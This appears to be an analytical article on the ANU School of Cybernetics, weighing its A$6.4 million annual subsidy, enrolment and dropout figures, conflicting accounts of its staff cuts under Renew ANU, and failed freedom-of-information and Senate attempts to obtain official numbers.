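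Cross-subsidy is normal at universities. The ANAO found that ANU has lost money on teaching domestic undergraduates since 2022 and made it back on postgraduates and international undergraduates. A former senior academic at ANU told Hare that universities are not-for-profit organisations and need profitable courses to pay for those that matter academically or strategically. The academic saw a possible strategic case for Cybernetics. Computing earns most of its surplus from undergraduates and international students but has few postgraduates and doctoral students. A school that attracts people from many disciplines could help the College attract more of both.

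Some early evidence supports the argument from growth. The first master's class drew 173 applicants for 16 places, according to Microsoft, and half of that class wanted to go on to a PhD. Woroni reported that the School had 15 doctoral students by 2025. But the master's programme has not grown. It admitted 16 students in each of its first two years and 14 in 2022, and Hare counted 15 enrolled in 2026. The School has chosen to keep its classes small, so it can hardly justify the subsidy by future growth in that programme. Doctoral training and research are a better basis for the strategic case, but the 2023 figures are least informative about those.

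Hare also reports that 89 of the 121 people who have enrolled since 2019 have graduated, and describes this as a dropout rate of 30%. The 32 who have not graduated are 26% of the total, and the true dropout rate is probably lower, because 23 people were still in the programme in 2026 (15 enrolled and eight active but not enrolled). If those 23 are among the 121, only nine people, or about 7%, have left without a degree.

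The main objections to the subsidy are its size and timing. A$6.4 million a year is a lot for so few students, and ANU was supporting the School while cutting jobs and courses elsewhere under Renew ANU. One insider told Hare that Cybernetics was among the worst examples of "bloat" at the university. The School of Music, which ANU singled out for cuts because it lost money, had a deficit of about A$3 million in 2023 with 138 students, or about A$22,000 per student. Cybernetics may still be worth having despite a loss of this size, but the university should explain clearly what it gets in return, which can't be judged from the cost per student.

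### The dispute over the 2025 cuts

ANU says the School took its share of the savings. David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, asked the university about hiring and promotions during Renew ANU. In the written answer that Hare quotes, ANU said Cybernetics had "contributed the largest budget cut of the academic entities" in its College, including a fall of about 30% in headcount. The whistleblower's data gives a different impression. The table shows full-time equivalents for both schools.

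| Staff | 2023 | September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics, academic | 18 | 22 | +22% |
| Cybernetics, other | 20 | 8 | −60% |
| Cybernetics, total | 38 | 30 | −21% |
| Computing, academic | 90 | 68 | −24% |
| Computing, professional | 23 | 23 | 0% |
| Computing, total | 113 | 91 | −19% |

Both accounts could be accurate, because they measure different things. Headcount includes each person once, however few hours they work. If a school went from 50 people (38 full-time equivalents) to 35 people (30 full-time equivalents), its headcount would fall by 30% and its full-time equivalents by 21%. The School seems to have part-time academics, since Woroni counted 28 academic staff in 2025, compared with the whistleblower's 22 full-time equivalents. Some of the 28 may instead hold unpaid posts. ANU told Hare that the 79 people on the School's website had a mix of paid and unpaid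 appointments.

The dates could also explain the difference. Renew ANU began in October 2024, and if the School had grown to about 43 full-time equivalents by then, the fall to 30 would be 30%. Departures after September 2025 could also explain it, since losing three or four more posts would bring the fall from the 2023 level of 38 to ANU's figure.

A fall in the School's staff does not always save ANU money. ANU moved some posts to its central divisions in July 2024, and if any of the School's 12 lost non-academic posts were among them, the university kept paying those salaries. According to ANU's *FAQs*, it planned for the College to meet its 2025 savings target through vacancies, retirements and normal turnover. A school could therefore lose many staff without anyone deciding to shrink it.

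The comparison with Computing gives ANU's claim some support. Cybernetics lost a slightly larger share of its staff, 21% against 19%. Computing lost far more staff in total, 22 full-time equivalents against eight, and all of its losses were academics. Cybernetics gained four academics over the same period, and its cut fell on the people who run courses, partnerships and operations. At the request of College staff, Woroni's editors added a line about "substantial cuts" to the School's budget, so that line is not independent confirmation.

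Official figures could settle the matter, and several people have tried to get them. In *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board*, Claire Fenwicke (2025), the editor of the news site Region Canberra, asked ANU in August 2025 under freedom of information law for the School's staff and student numbers, the proportion of students on scholarships, and correspondence about marking. The university found about 2,500 pages that might be relevant. In *Freedom Of Information Request 202500201*, its information officer, Peter Christensen (2025), gave notice in November that he intended to refuse the request because assessing the pages at five minutes each would take at least 480 hours. At that rate, 2,500 pages would take about 208 hours. He invited Fenwicke to narrow the request. This would probably have helped, since a few staff and student totals need far fewer pages than the correspondence.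 ANU received no reply within 14 days and treated the request as withdrawn.

At the end of July 2025, Pocock gave notice that he would ask the Senate to order the release of documents on the budgets ANU had allocated to its Colleges in 2024, Region Canberra (2025) reported. The government and the opposition voted down his motions for Renew ANU documents, according to Narooma News.
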